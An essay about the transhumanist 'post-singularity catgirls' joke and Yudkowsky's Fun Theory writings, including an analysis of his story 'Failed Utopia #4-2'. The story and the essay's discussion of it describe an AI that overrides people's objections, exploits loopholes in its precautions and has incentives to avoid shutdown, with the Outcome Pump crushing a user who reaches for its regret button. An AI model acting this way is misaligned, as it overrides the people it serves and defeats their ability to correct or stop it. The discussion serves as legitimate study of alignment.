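# Post-singularity catgirls: the transhumanist joke about what people want after superintelligence

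## What the joke says and where it came from

"Post-singularity catgirls" is a running joke among transhumanists and among the rationalists, the online community that grew up around the writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The joke is that if a friendly superintelligence gives people whatever they want, they will spend eternity with catgirls. The best-known version is a line that someone nicknamed "reedspacer" typed into a channel on IRC, an old internet chat system. "Living in your volcano lair with catgirls", reedspacer wrote, would probably mean "a vast increase in standard of living for most of humanity".

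Yudkowsky quoted the line in *Interpersonal Entanglement*, an essay of 20 January 2009. He did not date the remark, name the channel or explain who reedspacer was, so we know only that the line is older than the essay. He also proposed it, half seriously, as a minimum standard for utopias, which he called "Reedspacer's Lower Bound".

### The pieces of the joke

The Singularity is the point at which a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task, changes the world beyond prediction. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, did the most to spread the idea. In talk notes reproduced by the space-exploration site Centauri Dreams, he expected "creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension" and thought humans might either create them or become them. The catgirl joke assumes that this went well and that the AI in charge is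 a Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for a superintelligence whose goals are good for people.

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome limits such as ageing, death and fixed human abilities. *CGS Advocates for transhuman*, a page by critics of the movement, quotes Max More, one of the movement's founders, who wanted to remove our "expiration date" and to have "complete choice of our bodily form and function". Taken literally, these goals include both living for a million years and growing a tail.

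The volcano lair comes from spy films. In *You Only Live Twice* (1967), James Bond's enemy Blofeld runs his schemes from inside a hollow volcano in Japan. Such an extravagant home suits a joke about post-scarcity, a condition in which material goods cost almost nothing and the remaining question is what to want. The lair could just as well exist in full-dive virtual reality (FDVR), an imagined technology that supplies all the senses and is indistinguishable from the real world.

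Readers of Yudkowsky's essay debated the appeal of the volcano lair. One complained that a volcano sounded "dark and cramped and hellish". Another replied that people would get an "optimized meme-volcano lair", roomy, well lit and mostly safe, rather than a real volcano with gases and lava. A more serious complaint was that supervillains enjoy having what other people lack, and that it is "boring if everyone has a volcano lair". If so, post-scarcity spoils the lair by giving one to everybody, since people can't all be grander than their neighbours. A commenter countered with Minecraft, a building game in which players happily construct lairs although many others can have one too. That seems a fair answer for lairs, but less so for the commenter who wanted a doomsday weapon in order to be feared.

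In anime and manga, a catgirl is a girl with cat ears or a tail and an otherwise human body. Know Your Meme's *Cat Girl*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of internet jokes, traces the figure to Japanese popular exhibitions of the 1700s and partly credits the 1978 manga *The Star of Cottonland* for her modern popularity. Urban Dictionary had a definition of "catgirl" by August 2003, and people were joking about her online by 2004. One of Yudkowsky's commenters explained her appeal as a fantasy by saying that real cats and real girls can both be annoying, but "catgirls are only annoying if it's cute."

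The joke pairs the largest event in history with a teenager's daydream. It is a little hard to refute because reedspacer phrased it as a claim about living standards, and most people do live much worse than a Bond villain. The life it describes differs from wireheading because someone in a volcano lair still does things. Wireheading means getting pleasure by stimulating or altering the brain directly, without the activities that normally bring it.

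### The early record

The joke is said to have started on the mailing lists where transhumanists argued in the 1990s and 2000s. The Extropians were the oldest of these communities. *a double feature on the extropians*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes them as "techno-optimist transhumanist libertarians" and counts Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom among them. The World Transhumanist Association saw itself as the movement's moderate, liberal-democratic wing. SL4 was Yudkowsky's own list, for people already comfortable with the most extreme technological prospects.

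Searches of these lists by topic have turned up no post about catgirls. That is weak evidence that none exists, because a topic search can easily miss a passing joke and the Extropians' record is incomplete. A commenter on *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a browsing tool for the old messages, noted that the newer archive begins about a year and a half after the older one stops. An earlier mention of catgirls may well exist. A comment by Manuel_Mörtelmaier, a reader of Yudkowsky's, cites "CatAI (1998)", but this almost certainly refers to Yudkowsky's early paper *Coding a Transhuman AI*, which has nothing to do with cats.

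The most similar joke with a known date is Yudkowsky's *HUMOR*, posted to SL4 on 2 October 2003. It parodies the rulebook for GURPS, a tabletop role-playing game. Players whose characters try to build a Friendly AI and fail badly enough must roll three ten-sided dice and look up the result in a table. On a ten, the AI "locks onto a bizarre subculture" and imposes it on all of human space. The examples include furry fandom (whose members enjoy humanlike animal characters) and pornographic anime. On an eleven, the project has built "the perfect girlfriend/boyfriend" instead of the intended AI for the whole species, and the players determine gender and orientation at random.

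The table doesn't use the word "catgirl", and calling either entry the same joke would be a stretch. But the joke's ingredients appear there side by side, more than five years before the essay: anime, the made-to-order lover, and a superintelligence that gives people something embarrassing. Yudkowsky classed both outcomes as failures, but some readers disagreed. When somebody later reposted the table on the rationalist forum LessWrong as *Humor*, one commenter thought several of the outcomes sounded "genuinely awesome" and listed the anime one among their favourites. Another said the whole thing looked more like a table of critical successes.

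The catgirls first appear in a conversation that Yudkowsky recalled in *Interpersonal Entanglement*. A friend told him he wanted to spend "a million years" having sex with catgirls after the Singularity. Yudkowsky predicted that he would get bored, the friend proposed to edit the boredom out of his brain, and the exchange ended in a written scream. A couple of years later, the friend said he had matured and took back the wish. Yudkowsky laughed at him for giving up a million-year plan after two years without meeting a single catgirl.

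This anecdote is the only evidence of the joke's age. The friend recanted before 20 January 2009, about two years after expressing the wish, so the wish dates from around the start of 2007 at the latest, though how much earlier is unknown. The anecdote is also Yudkowsky's memory of a private chat, and he warned that his quotations were not verbatim. He did not name the friend. A commenter under the essay lamented having told "Eliezer about my specific catgirl fantasy" and so ruining it for everybody, but this reads like a joke and does not identify the friend.

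Yudkowsky admitted in the same essay that he had told the joke himself "now and then", as a fundraising pitch: "Donate now, and get a free catgirl or catboy after the Singularity!" He signed his SL4 posts as a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a charity that aimed to make the Singularity go well. The joke likens saving the world to a radio station's pledge drive, with a gift for every donor. He didn't say when he had told it, so the essay remains the earliest dated text found that connects catgirls with the Singularity, although by his account the connection was at least two years old when he wrote it down.

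### What Yudkowsky meant by the word

Yudkowsky explained that in futuristic talk he used "catgirl" to mean a "nonsentient romantic/sex partner". Nonsentient here means having no experiences or feelings, however lifelike the behaviour. The definition doesn't require cat features, so a partner with ordinary ears counts if it is made to order and nonsentient. The word also covers catboys.

The term "catgirl" in this sense excludes two things that an outsider might include. One is a sentient being created to staff the lair, which Yudkowsky set aside as raising a different class of objections. The other is an existing person who chooses to take on feline form, which struck him as "scarcely different from wearing lingerie". A commenter who expected there to be many such people proposed calling them "furmods", and someone else suggested that it would be politer to wait until they existed and let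 them name themselves.

A reader whom the others addressed as Doug objected to using "catgirl" for a partner with no inner life. He pointed out that catgirls in fiction have minds and are "every bit as sentient as Captain Picard" of *Star Trek*. He suggested "fembot" instead, but another commenter asked why somebody couldn't program a fembot to be sentient.

Yudkowsky conceded the main point, that the "overwhelming majority" of fictional catgirls were sentient. But so were most fictional androids, he replied, and the real fembots of the day were nothing like what he had in mind. He added that his friend had said "catgirls" rather than "fembots" for a reason. Then he apologised for overloading the term, as programmers call giving one name a second meaning, and hoped that "the spirit of lost C'Mell" would forgive him.

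C'Mell is the heroine of "The Ballad of Lost C'Mell" (1962) by the American science-fiction writer Cordwainer Smith. In Smith's far future, humans have reshaped animals into "underpeople", who look nearly human, do much of the work and have almost no rights. C'Mell, who is descended from cats, works as a hostess for visitors from other planets and conspires with a sympathetic official to win her people better treatment. The apology is apt because Smith's society refuses to count C'Mell as a person, and Yudkowsky used the name of her kind for something that isn't a person.

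She is not the only possible ancestor. Science fiction has so many cats that a Los Angeles convention in 2012 held a panel on whether there were too many, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Cats*. One reader who had never seen the word "catgirl" before asked whether it came from the Man-Kzin Wars, a series of stories about Larry Niven's catlike aliens, the Kzinti, whose females are barely sentient. He was told it came from anime, though a Kzin female would fit Yudkowsky's definition much better than most anime characters do.

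Doug had a point about the drawbacks of this usage. Yudkowsky used a plainer word, "sexbots", once in the essay. By keeping "catgirl" he stayed close to the fantasy people reported, but he also made it easy for readers to take the word in a different sense. One commenter declined his advice and asked for a catgirl who was "optimized AND sentient", which his definition excludes. "Nonsentient" also caused some confusion, though less. A reader observed that even insects are sentient on some definitions, and another replied that Yudkowsky used the word to mean "not-a-person", a looser standard under which a partner with the feelings of a dog might still count as a catgirl.

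### Genetically engineered catgirls

A different and far better-known catgirl joke developed outside these circles. Its premise is that scientists should drop their other work and breed real catgirls. Know Your Meme's *Genetically Engineered Catgirls* dates it to 20 April 2008, when an AnimeForum user called Amray asked other members whether they would get a catgirl if catgirls existed. Some replied that catgirls would have to come from mutation or genetic engineering. In January 2011 a YouTuber speculated about making them with a bacteriophage, which wouldn't work because bacteriophages are viruses that infect only bacteria. A Facebook page named "Genetically Engineered Catgirls For Domestic Ownership" followed on 6 April 2012.

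On 21 January 2014 the joke appeared on the White House petitions website. *Start an organization to research the possibilities of genetically engineering kawaii cat-girls* (D.H., 2014) said that the need for catgirls had gone beyond lust or desire and "crash landed on 'needed for survival.'" ("Kawaii" is Japanese for cute.) D.H. predicted that some women would feel objectified or replaced, denied that this was the aim, and promised jobs for hundreds of people, if not thousands. On 1 January 2018 a website opened with a donation button and a slogan saying that every dollar spent on something else is "a dollar not spent on genetically engineered Catgirls for domestic ownership". A doctored BBC headline and a fabricated tweet in Elon Musk's name appeared the next month.

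Like Yudkowsky's pitch, the donation site's joke is a deadpan request for money that offers catgirls in return. But the site's slogan works only if dollars are scarce, while the transhumanist joke is set after scarcity has ended. The products also differ. A catgirl from a genetics laboratory would be a living animal with a brain, presumably a sentient one, and "domestic ownership" of her would raise the objections that Yudkowsky set aside.

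No evidence found so far links the two. Know Your Meme's history of the meme doesn't mention the Singularity, Yudkowsky or any transhumanist mailing list, and D.H. did not bring up AI. The AnimeForum thread cannot have inspired Yudkowsky's friend, who by Yudkowsky's reckoning had made his wish more than a year earlier. The closest thing to a link is a comment under *Interpersonal Entanglement* whose writer thought that the "quickest path to catpersons from here" was to genetically engineer a creature with a human body and a cat's brain. That writer could have got the idea from the meme, or could just as easily have thought of it alone, as the AnimeForum users apparently did. Most likely, two groups of people who watched the same cartoons independently made similar jokes about them.

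## Yudkowsky's argument against catgirls

Yudkowsky wrote *Interpersonal Entanglement* as part of Fun Theory, his 2008–2009 series of posts on what would make a very long and unconstrained life worth living. According to LessWrong's summary page, *Fun Theory*, the aim was to preserve people's curiosity and love of learning without leaving them bored once their enhanced intellects had "exhausted all challenges".

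### The lair as a minimum

Reedspacer's Lower Bound is a test for proposed utopias. A proposal fails if living in it would be less fun than living in a volcano lair with catgirls or catboys, in which case people should build the lair instead. Yudkowsky thought the test would rule out "a surprising number of proposals", including the Christian heaven.

He returned to the subject of heaven a few days later in *31 Laws of Fun* (26 January 2009), his summary of the series for people who want to imagine a better world. He advises them to picture a typical day for somebody who has lived in the utopia for a while, and to ignore the moment of hearing the good news. An exhausted peasant will be delighted to hear about streets of gold and no more work. Two months later, the gold is just paving and the day's activity is singing hymns, which nobody can complain about because believers are supposed to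 enjoy it. Life in the lair would be much better than this if the hymns really do go on forever.

Readers disagreed about whether Christians believe in a heaven of endless hymns. One who had spent two years at a Bible college objected that the singing comes from an earlier part of Revelation, during the apocalypse, and that the closing chapters never mention eternal singing. Another reader, Timwi, replied under *31 Laws of Fun* that the phrase means heaven as Christians today imagine it, while someone else thought most believers would reject the hymns as a caricature. A commenter on the catgirl essay cited the Spiritualist principle of "continuous development for every human soul". A heaven like that could well be better than the lair, and it resembles Yudkowsky's own rule that a person's life should keep getting better. The test therefore rules out the cartoon version of heaven, but perhaps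 not much else in Christianity.

Reedspacer claimed only that the lair would improve most people's lives. Yudkowsky added that no utopia should be less fun than the lair, which makes sense if anybody able to build a worse utopia could build the lair instead. Neither claim makes the lair a good final goal, so Yudkowsky could endorse the lair as a minimum and argue against the catgirls without contradicting himself.

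*Book Review*, a later essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten about Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, uses a different worst case: safe wireheading, in which anyone who can't think of anything better to do can live "in perfect bliss forever". The lair would be worse than this if pleasure were the only measure. To prefer the lair, you have to think that fun includes doing things.

### Why editing out boredom horrified him

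When the friend who wanted a million years of catgirls proposed to edit out his own boredom, Yudkowsky only screamed. One reader called this "a frightened response rather than an argument". Another guessed that Yudkowsky meant "if you're willing to do that why don't you just wirehead yourself?" Yudkowsky had argued something close to this two days earlier in *In Praise of Boredom* (18 January 2009).

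In that post he listed sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important human qualities, and said that losing any one of them would lose "most of the expected value of the Future". He used "boredom" to mean, roughly, the sense that an activity has stopped teaching you anything new. Playing the same level of Super Mario Brothers forever ought to bore you, even if the pixels are a slightly different colour each time.

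He then considered minds that lack this sense. An AI that wants only paperclips will look for better ways of making them until further searching is no longer worthwhile, and then repeat the best method it knows forever. Aliens with no taste for novelty might find the best level of their best video game and all replay it forever. Or they might "collapse themselves into orgasmium", matter that feels pleasure and does nothing else.

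The friend was volunteering to become one of those aliens. After the edit, whatever he did with his catgirls on the first day would satisfy him just as well for the next 365 million days. Without boredom, he also wouldn't notice that anything was missing.

This is an instance of what Yudkowsky called the complexity of value. On this view, humans have many separate values that don't reduce to one simple principle such as pleasure, and a future that lacks just one of them can be nearly worthless even if it satisfies all the others. Someone who holds this view would therefore be alarmed by a proposal to delete one for convenience.

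Some readers of the boredom post doubted that Yudkowsky was describing human boredom. One, whom the others addressed as Robin (presumably the economist Robin Hanson), said that many people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and that when they do want a new car, they want it for status rather than for learning. Another contrasted people who can play Mario Kart thousands of times with people who must have the latest Final Fantasy.

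Yudkowsky allowed exceptions. Nobody should get bored with breathing, which is too basic to vary, or with thinking, which stays the same activity while its content changes endlessly. A commenter suggested adding sexual fidelity, which slightly helps the friend's case. A man who edited his brain to stay in love with his wife for a million years wouldn't seem monstrous, because she and their life together would keep changing. The friend's edit looks worse because he expected to need it, which suggests that his catgirls would have stopped surprising him.

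The scream alone doesn't prove the plan is bad by Yudkowsky's own standards, because a good plan can still horrify people. He wrote in *Eutopia is Scary*, another post in the series, that the future "would discomfort us because it is better". He also explained this particular wish more mildly, saying that the friend hadn't really felt how long a million years is, had imagined only the moment of getting the good news, and was caught up in a very specific fantasy.

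### The argument about romance

A catgirl owner who left his brain alone would still face Yudkowsky's main objection, which goes roughly like this:

1. Romance between two people is among the most complex things that humans do, and perhaps the most complex thing they do for fun.
2. A nonsentient partner turns it into a single-player game. The pleasure is still there, but the other mind is gone.
3. If people get the pleasure that way, human life loses its most complex kind of fun.
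4. Human life is poorer without that complexity.

He concluded that catgirls would be "a major step in the wrong direction".

For the first premise, he argued that brains are the most complicated things around and that people underrate what their own brains do without apparent effort, which is why calculus feels harder than love. Love combines being nice to kin, negotiating with allies and outsmarting enemies. It also involves sympathy, the subject of *Sympathetic Minds* (19 January 2009), which he posted the day before the catgirl essay. There he used "empathy" for predicting another mind by making your own brain behave like it, and "sympathy" for smiling when the other person smiles and hurting when they hurt. A mind without sympathy treats other people as machines with levers. Two lovers constantly affect each other's feelings, which is the entanglement in the catgirl essay's title. A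 nonsentient partner can smile back but feels no happiness that the other person could share.

One reader ranked romance third in complexity, after parenting and politics. Another said that fights with a partner were never about "anything particularly mysterious or complex". But even if romance is only the third most complex part of human life, people would lose a lot without it.

The fourth premise is shakier. One reader asked what was so bad about "sterile simplicity", given that sterile can mean clean and safe. Another imagined someone at the dawn of agriculture who feared that the grain silo would end the honest work of gathering and tracking. That person would have been right that plentiful food changes what it is to be human, but hardly anybody wants to go back. The comparison is a good one because hunting was also complex and absorbing. Yudkowsky could answer that farming freed people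 for other complicated pursuits, while nothing in the lair replaces romance, but the claim about the lair is a guess about how people there would spend their time.

Yudkowsky also predicted that men and women would drift apart. Evolution made the sexes need each other without making either good at pleasing the other, which he called a "statistical sex problem". If you plotted how often men want sex and how often women do, the two graphs wouldn't match. Catgirls and catboys would end this frustration, but men and women would no longer have contact with each other. He pictured men taking the east side of the galaxy and women the west, and found this "kind of sad".

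Yudkowsky proposed instead "a few psychological nudges" to the desires or behaviour of both sexes. He was willing to bet that these could remove 90% of the needless frustration for large parts of the population, but gave no basis for the figure. In the comments he sketched a bargain in which men would become better at reading women's minds, and in return the gap in sex drive would close more by raising women's than by lowering men's.

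The reader who had asked about sterile simplicity pointed out that a psychological nudge is also a brain modification, and accused Yudkowsky of objecting to such changes only when he disliked their purpose. A commenter called Ghatanathoah defended him, arguing that learning a language also modifies the brain but nobody equates it with a lobotomy. Ghatanathoah couldn't say exactly what the acceptable changes have in common. In *31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky offered the rough rule of trying to change the environment before changing minds, and then preferring small changes to big ones. By that rule, adjusting how much people want something is safer than deleting boredom. The rule doesn't settle another commenter's question of whether people who refused the nudge would benefit from everyone else's improvement without changing themselves, or whether somebody would force them to change.

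At the end of the essay, Yudkowsky admitted that he couldn't argue that his wish for humanity to stay together "should be binding on someone who doesn't have it". His argument therefore gives people who share his values reasons to turn catgirls down, but it doesn't justify forbidding them to anyone else. One reader said the post would have been a problem without that line, but still chose the perfectly tailored nonsentient partner.

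### Replies from the thread

A reader called Steppenwolf thought Yudkowsky was imagining catgirls who were "too easy". Steppenwolf questioned whether chess against a computer is a single-player game, since the program is a real opponent even though it has no experiences. The world's best player might rightly find it more interesting to play than a human, and a well-designed catgirl could be demanding in the same way. Steppenwolf also argued that if designers searched all possible minds for the partner who would make someone's life go best, they might find her far outside the human range. Insisting on human partners might then mean a "staggering" loss in quality of life. Steppenwolf accepted that a partner's being human might be worth even that loss, but didn't want Yudkowsky to understate it.

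This seriously weakens the second premise, because it shows that something can be complex without being sentient. Another commenter, pnrjulius, replied that somebody who plays only against a computer misses the chance to play with friends. A third, MikkW, found chess against an AI "pretty compelling". They can both be right. Chess programs have been beating world champions since the 1990s and people still play each other, so presumably they want something from an opponent besides good moves.

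Yudkowsky feared a lair with "no one there who's real except you", and he answered Steppenwolf with a dilemma. Suppose you live with a nonsentient partner. If you sympathise with her, you must either deceive yourself into caring about a person who doesn't exist or change your values until it no longer matters to you whether she exists. If you don't, you go without sympathy in love, and you also miss any closer forms of it the future might bring, such as a telepathic bond between lovers.

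The dilemma is a better argument than the one about complexity. It applies however intricate the catgirl is, because it depends on people caring whether somebody really loves them as well as whether it feels that way. It isn't conclusive, because readers cry over characters in novels without believing the characters are real or changing their own values, though few readers would accept a novel in place of a marriage. The dilemma also doesn't apply to someone who never cared whether the partner was real.

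One commenter noted that the lair presumably comes with a private hoverjet, so anybody who got bored, even after a million years, could fly out to meet other people who had got bored too. That seems right for people who can still get bored. But the friend planned to remove his own boredom, which is what would have made him leave, and this may be the best justification for the scream.

Other people might not leave either. The commenter DanArmak expected the technology to be such a strong superstimulus, an artificial version of something we evolved to want, that almost everyone would choose it. Yudkowsky warned in *31 Laws of Fun* against adding options on the theory that "people can always just say no", because someone who lives beside a huge and dangerous temptation has to resist it every time. Another reader, elspood, would let people explore catgirls as long as they could safely return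 to other minds and always knew what their partners were.

Some readers wanted both catgirls and human partners. Nazgulnarsil called Yudkowsky "remarkably binary" and thought that an occasional afternoon with a simulated lover would make human relationships healthier. Ghatanathoah compared this with pornography, which people find sad as a substitute for human partners but mostly don't find sad as a small addition to a healthy relationship. Mike Blume saw a continuum that already includes boy bands and the love interests in science-fiction shows, and wondered where along it people should start objecting. These responses weaken the third premise, which requires catgirls to replace human love for most people rather than supplement it. Yudkowsky partly conceded the point. When nazgulnarsil accused him of wanting to keep people a little hungry so that they would appreciate their food, he said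 that a little hunger was fine and that he wanted to fix the massive mismatch between the sexes.

Yudkowsky responded differently to the complaint that a lair is worth less once everybody has one. He said the urge to compare living standards was one of the few parts of human nature he would "seriously consider eliminating outright". He suggested a gentler option of surrounding people with nonsentient figures of lower rank so that they would feel they belonged to the elite, though he wasn't sure that human brains compete with nonpeople at all. A reader objected that the drive for status had built civilisation and that removing it would be much worse than catgirls. The exchange is awkward for Yudkowsky, who had screamed at a friend for wanting to delete a single emotion. He could say that envy contributes less to a good life than boredom does, but he would have to argue for that, and people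 who enjoy being grander than their neighbours would disagree.

### Partners who are people

Several commenters didn't want nonsentient partners. Kaj expected most people to prefer companions with minds, who would have their own lives and join society like everyone else, leaving the sexes no reason to separate. Grant wondered why anyone would settle for a catgirl when they could make a perfectly suited human. Someone replied that if catgirls reach the market first, companies may shape people's preferences until they truly prefer catgirls.

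Kaj also thought that the easiest way to make a companion seem sentient was probably to make it sentient, and cited the debate about philosophical zombies, imaginary beings physically identical to humans but without consciousness. Yudkowsky had argued that such beings are impossible, but his argument concerns exact physical duplicates. A catgirl could work quite differently inside, so the argument doesn't rule out a convincing partner who feels nothing. It does suggest that the more convincing she is, the harder it becomes to be sure that she feels nothing.

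A sentient partner mostly escapes the argument about romance, because romance with her is a multiplayer game again. The objection to making her concerns her own welfare. Yudkowsky held that no one should create a new kind of person lightly, and that anyone who does must make sure the person has a life worth living. He worried even about the models an AI might build to predict people, since a detailed enough model could itself be a conscious mind, trapped inside the AI. He therefore wanted a way to tell that something is definitely not a person. A manufacturer of catgirls would need the same test, and if it wrongly classified them as nonpersons, customers would be keeping people as possessions.

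Her happiness might not settle the matter. Yudkowsky wrote in *31 Laws of Fun* that the citizens of a good world shouldn't be pawns of more powerful gods, "still less their sculpted material". He was thinking of people whose lives a superior being arranges for them, but the phrase also fits a woman designed to love one particular customer. Her maker could reply that parents also create people and shape what they want. They do, but they don't normally raise a daughter to adore a man they have already chosen, and they expect her to be able to leave him. Kaj's companions, with their separate lives, could presumably leave too, so they would be much less certain to stay than the catgirls of the joke. Kaj recognised that some people would want "devoted slaves" instead, but set them aside as a minority.

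Yudkowsky restated his conclusion in *31 Laws of Fun* without using the word "catgirl". He wrote that reducing people's need to deal with one another simplifies human existence, so anyone imagining a utopia should resist giving people "artificially perfect sexual/romantic partners". They should instead slightly adjust the distributions of people's desires and attributes until the problem between the sexes is solvable, and leave people to solve it. In his view, love needn't be easy, but it shouldn't be "pointlessly, unresolvably frustrating".

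The new wording leaves out "nonsentient", so it also covers a perfect partner who has a mind. In the essay, he hoped the nudges would preserve, among other things, the interest of "loving someone who isn't tailored to your desires". That may be why he wanted the broader wording, since a partner made to order is tailored whether or not she is sentient.

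## How the AI in "Failed Utopia #4-2" goes wrong

On 21 January 2009, the day after the catgirl essay, Yudkowsky published "Failed Utopia #4-2", a short story about made-to-order partners who do have minds. It illustrates his fear in the essay that such partners would drive men and women apart, though in the story an AI separates them by force.

Stephen Grass wakes in a windowless stone cell where everything falls too slowly. He is younger, a fingertip he lost years ago is back, and his wedding ring is missing. The most beautiful woman he has ever met is crying in a corner and insisting that she had nothing to do with it. He tells her that he's happily married, and she replies that he no longer is.

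A withered figure tells Stephen that it has sent all the men to one place and all the women to another, and has created new partners for both. Stephen's wife Helen and daughter Lisa are well, but he won't see them for a long time. Stephen asks the figure to die, and it vanishes. He walks out under two small moons and vomits on the grass of Mars. The women are evidently on Venus, as in the title of the self-help book *Men Are from Mars, Women Are from Venus*.

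### One goal and 107 precautions

The figure tells its history as a fable. A fool who was "almost wise" found an infant genie, too weak to grant wishes, and raised it. He wished only for people to be happy, because he thought happiness contained every other wish. He used stories of happy people to teach the genie that hard work lifts people up, unearned wealth brings them down, and love outlasts possessions.

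The genie asked about other methods, such as drugs and pleasant lies, and the fool ruled them out. He made it never want to lie, arrange people's lives or, above all, tamper with their minds. Eventually he had a list of 107 precautions. Then the genie grew to full power in about three hours, sooner than he expected.

The AI's reasoning about love runs roughly as follows:

1. People should be as happy as possible.
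2. Even in true love, what men and women want differs too much from what the other sex is like for either to be as happy as possible.
3. Closing that gap would mean altering minds, which the AI is built not to want.
4. It should therefore leave the minds alone and replace the partners.

The precaution the fool cared about most is thus the one that splits humanity. In the essay, Yudkowsky proposed fixing the same mismatch with a few small psychological nudges, but this AI can't nudge anybody. It also takes his advice to change the environment before changing minds to an absurd extreme, giving people new planets, bodies and partners while leaving their minds as they were.

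Some of the changes are generous. Stephen will not age, guards in the air prevent lethal violence, lesser injuries heal, and he can thrive on cake and cookies. But Mars has no industry, so the men will have to reinvent technology. The AI presumably arranged this because it learned that hard work is good for people.

The AI's precautions also have loopholes. It avoids calling itself an Artificial Intelligence because Stephen would draw false conclusions from the term. The woman it created uses the term anyway, and it shrugs, since it didn't choose her words. A reader called AdeleneDawner noticed a bigger loophole of the same kind: the AI modifies people's desires "by proxy", through the partners it gives them. Another reader suspected that even the woman's panic was useful to the AI, because Stephen would have found a calm woman creepy and might have blamed her for what the AI did. Moving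 billions of people to other planets also seems to count as arranging their lives, though the precaution against that may cover only scripting their days in detail. The AI's creator would have seen the problem at once, but the AI follows the precaution only as he built it.

In his 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky had already explained why such lists fail. He imagined an "Outcome Pump", a device that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. Your mother is trapped in a burning building and you are in a wheelchair, so you set the pump to get her as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If you rule out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck.

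Each patch to a wish rules out one disaster that you have already imagined. Yudkowsky concluded that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". The fool's wish for happiness, for example, leaves out keeping promises, which Stephen values even at some cost to his happiness. Some readers of the story still began drafting more precautions. One commenter compared these precautions to a joke in the cartoon *Futurama*, in which an iceberg penetrates all 7,000 hulls of a ship and Fry asks when humanity will learn to build one with 7,001.

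### Why protest fails

Stephen says he doesn't want any of this. The AI replies that it can already predict every argument he will make. It knows that people would have wished to program it differently if they had foreseen the consequences, and it knows exactly how, but it "was not programmed to care."

None of the 107 precautions makes the AI stop when somebody objects. The fool left that out on purpose, because people can be wrong about what will make them happy. This was partly sensible, since a child who objects to going to the dentist should probably still go. But the AI admits that Stephen is not mistaken "in any real sense". He would not willingly break his promises to Helen, so the AI breaks up the marriage without asking him.

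An argument can change what the AI does only if it concerns something the AI wants. A reader called blacktrance made such an argument, that some people would resent losing their spouses so much that they would be less happy for life. The AI would have to take that seriously, though it would presumably say that it had already taken this resentment into account.

Commenters argued at length about whether a genie that understands words must also respect intentions. The dispute began when a reader proposed a wish he hoped was safe, which was for the future to turn out so that he didn't regret making the wish. Others replied that the genie could remove his capacity for regret or squash him.

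Will_Newsome objected that a genie willing to work out the literal meaning of a request would also work out its obvious implications, since both take the same grasp of language, and that someone would have to make a genie literal-minded on purpose. In reply, wedrifid said "That doesn't follow," because caring about the words is different from caring about the intention. Another reader, private_messaging, pointed out that literal genies already exist as compilers, which translate a programmer's code into machine instructions regardless of what the programmer wants. Later, wedrifid agreed that a genie that honours implied meanings might be ten times safer, but would still use one only in desperation.

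Will_Newsome's point about language is a good one, but it doesn't apply to Stephen's AI, which isn't misreading anybody. The fool who built it had to set its goal while it was too immature to understand what he meant. By the time it understood him perfectly, it already had a different goal, and it judged that adopting his real wishes would make people less happy. He could have built it to do whatever he really meant, but only if he had known how to put that goal into the immature AI. Yudkowsky drew the same distinction between understanding and goals in May 2024, when he added a note to the Outcome Pump essay complaining that people misrepresented it. He wrote that he had never claimed a superintelligence couldn't understand human values, and that his point was about how much has to go into what it wants.

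Language models make it look easier than it did in 2009 for an AI to understand what people want. They can explain at length why Stephen is upset, and the essay *Varieties of Doom* argues that AIs will probably understand our goals before they become superintelligent. It is harder to check whether an AI cares about those goals. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares address this in *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book. Some versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI, resist attempts to make them harmful, but the supplement argues that this isn't strong evidence that they care about real harmlessness. A model that cared about a rough substitute would also resist, and the difference might appear only once it was smarter. Similarly, evolution "trained" humans to pass on their genes, but they went on to invent birth control.

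That seems right about the strength of the evidence, although a model that truly cared would also resist. Stephen at least knows that his AI doesn't care, because it never wants to lie and tells him so outright.

### The 90% rule

One of the precautions makes the AI shut down once 90% of the human species has asked for its death. It tells Stephen that the figure is roughly 89.8%, and moments later it is gone. Stephen wanted it dead, but its changes remain and he is still on Mars. One reader thought the AI's creator should at least have made it undo its changes before shutting down.

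The figure of 89.8% is hard to believe. According to UN estimates, the world had about 6.8 billion people in 2009, of whom about 27% were under 15 and a little over 9% were under five. If only people aged 15 or over could ask for the AI's death, the total could never pass about 73%, and the AI would never shut down. If everyone aged five or over could ask, the total could reach about 91%. To get to 89.8%, about 99% of them must have asked already, including people whose bodies the AI had just restored and people who were glad to be rid of their spouses. Going from 89.8% to 90% would take another 14 million requests.

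One reader accepted the figure and inferred that the AI must have done something far worse that the story doesn't show, such as leaving the children on Earth to die. Another thought that children torn from their families might well be upset enough to wish the AI dead. It is more likely that Yudkowsky forgot to account for babies, since he wrote the story in one night.

It is puzzling that an AI that can predict every argument didn't foresee its own shutdown. One reader pointed out that it could have avoided the shutdown by doing nothing. Someone replied that the precaution is probably a fixed rule of the form "If X happens, shut down", with no penalty attached.

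Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI scores the old world at 5 for happiness and the new one at 8. Under a fixed shutdown rule, being shut down doesn't lower the score and the new world survives it, so the AI goes ahead. If its goals instead include a penalty of 10 for being shut down, the new world scores −2 and the AI leaves people alone, unless it can find a way to stop them from asking for the shutdown, which would restore the full 8.

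The Outcome Pump has a penalty of this kind, giving a huge negative value to any future in which the user presses its emergency "Regret Button". When the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and crushes them. The pump does this without malice, because a dead user can't press the button. A reward for shutting down would be no better. One reader thought such a reward would make "almost perfect sense" of the plot, since the AI would then infuriate 90% of humanity as fast as possible to get it.

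The fixed rule doesn't fully solve the puzzle, because an AI that wants people to be happy could do more for them by staying on. To stay on, it should have introduced its changes gently and kept the requests below 90%. It hints at unfinished plans when it tells Stephen to be glad that it didn't last longer. Perhaps another precaution stops it from managing its own popularity, or perhaps it got nearly everything it wanted on the first day. A real designer would face the same difficulty, since a machine with a goal has some reason to avoid being switched off even when nobody has written in a penalty for shutdown.

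### The verthandi

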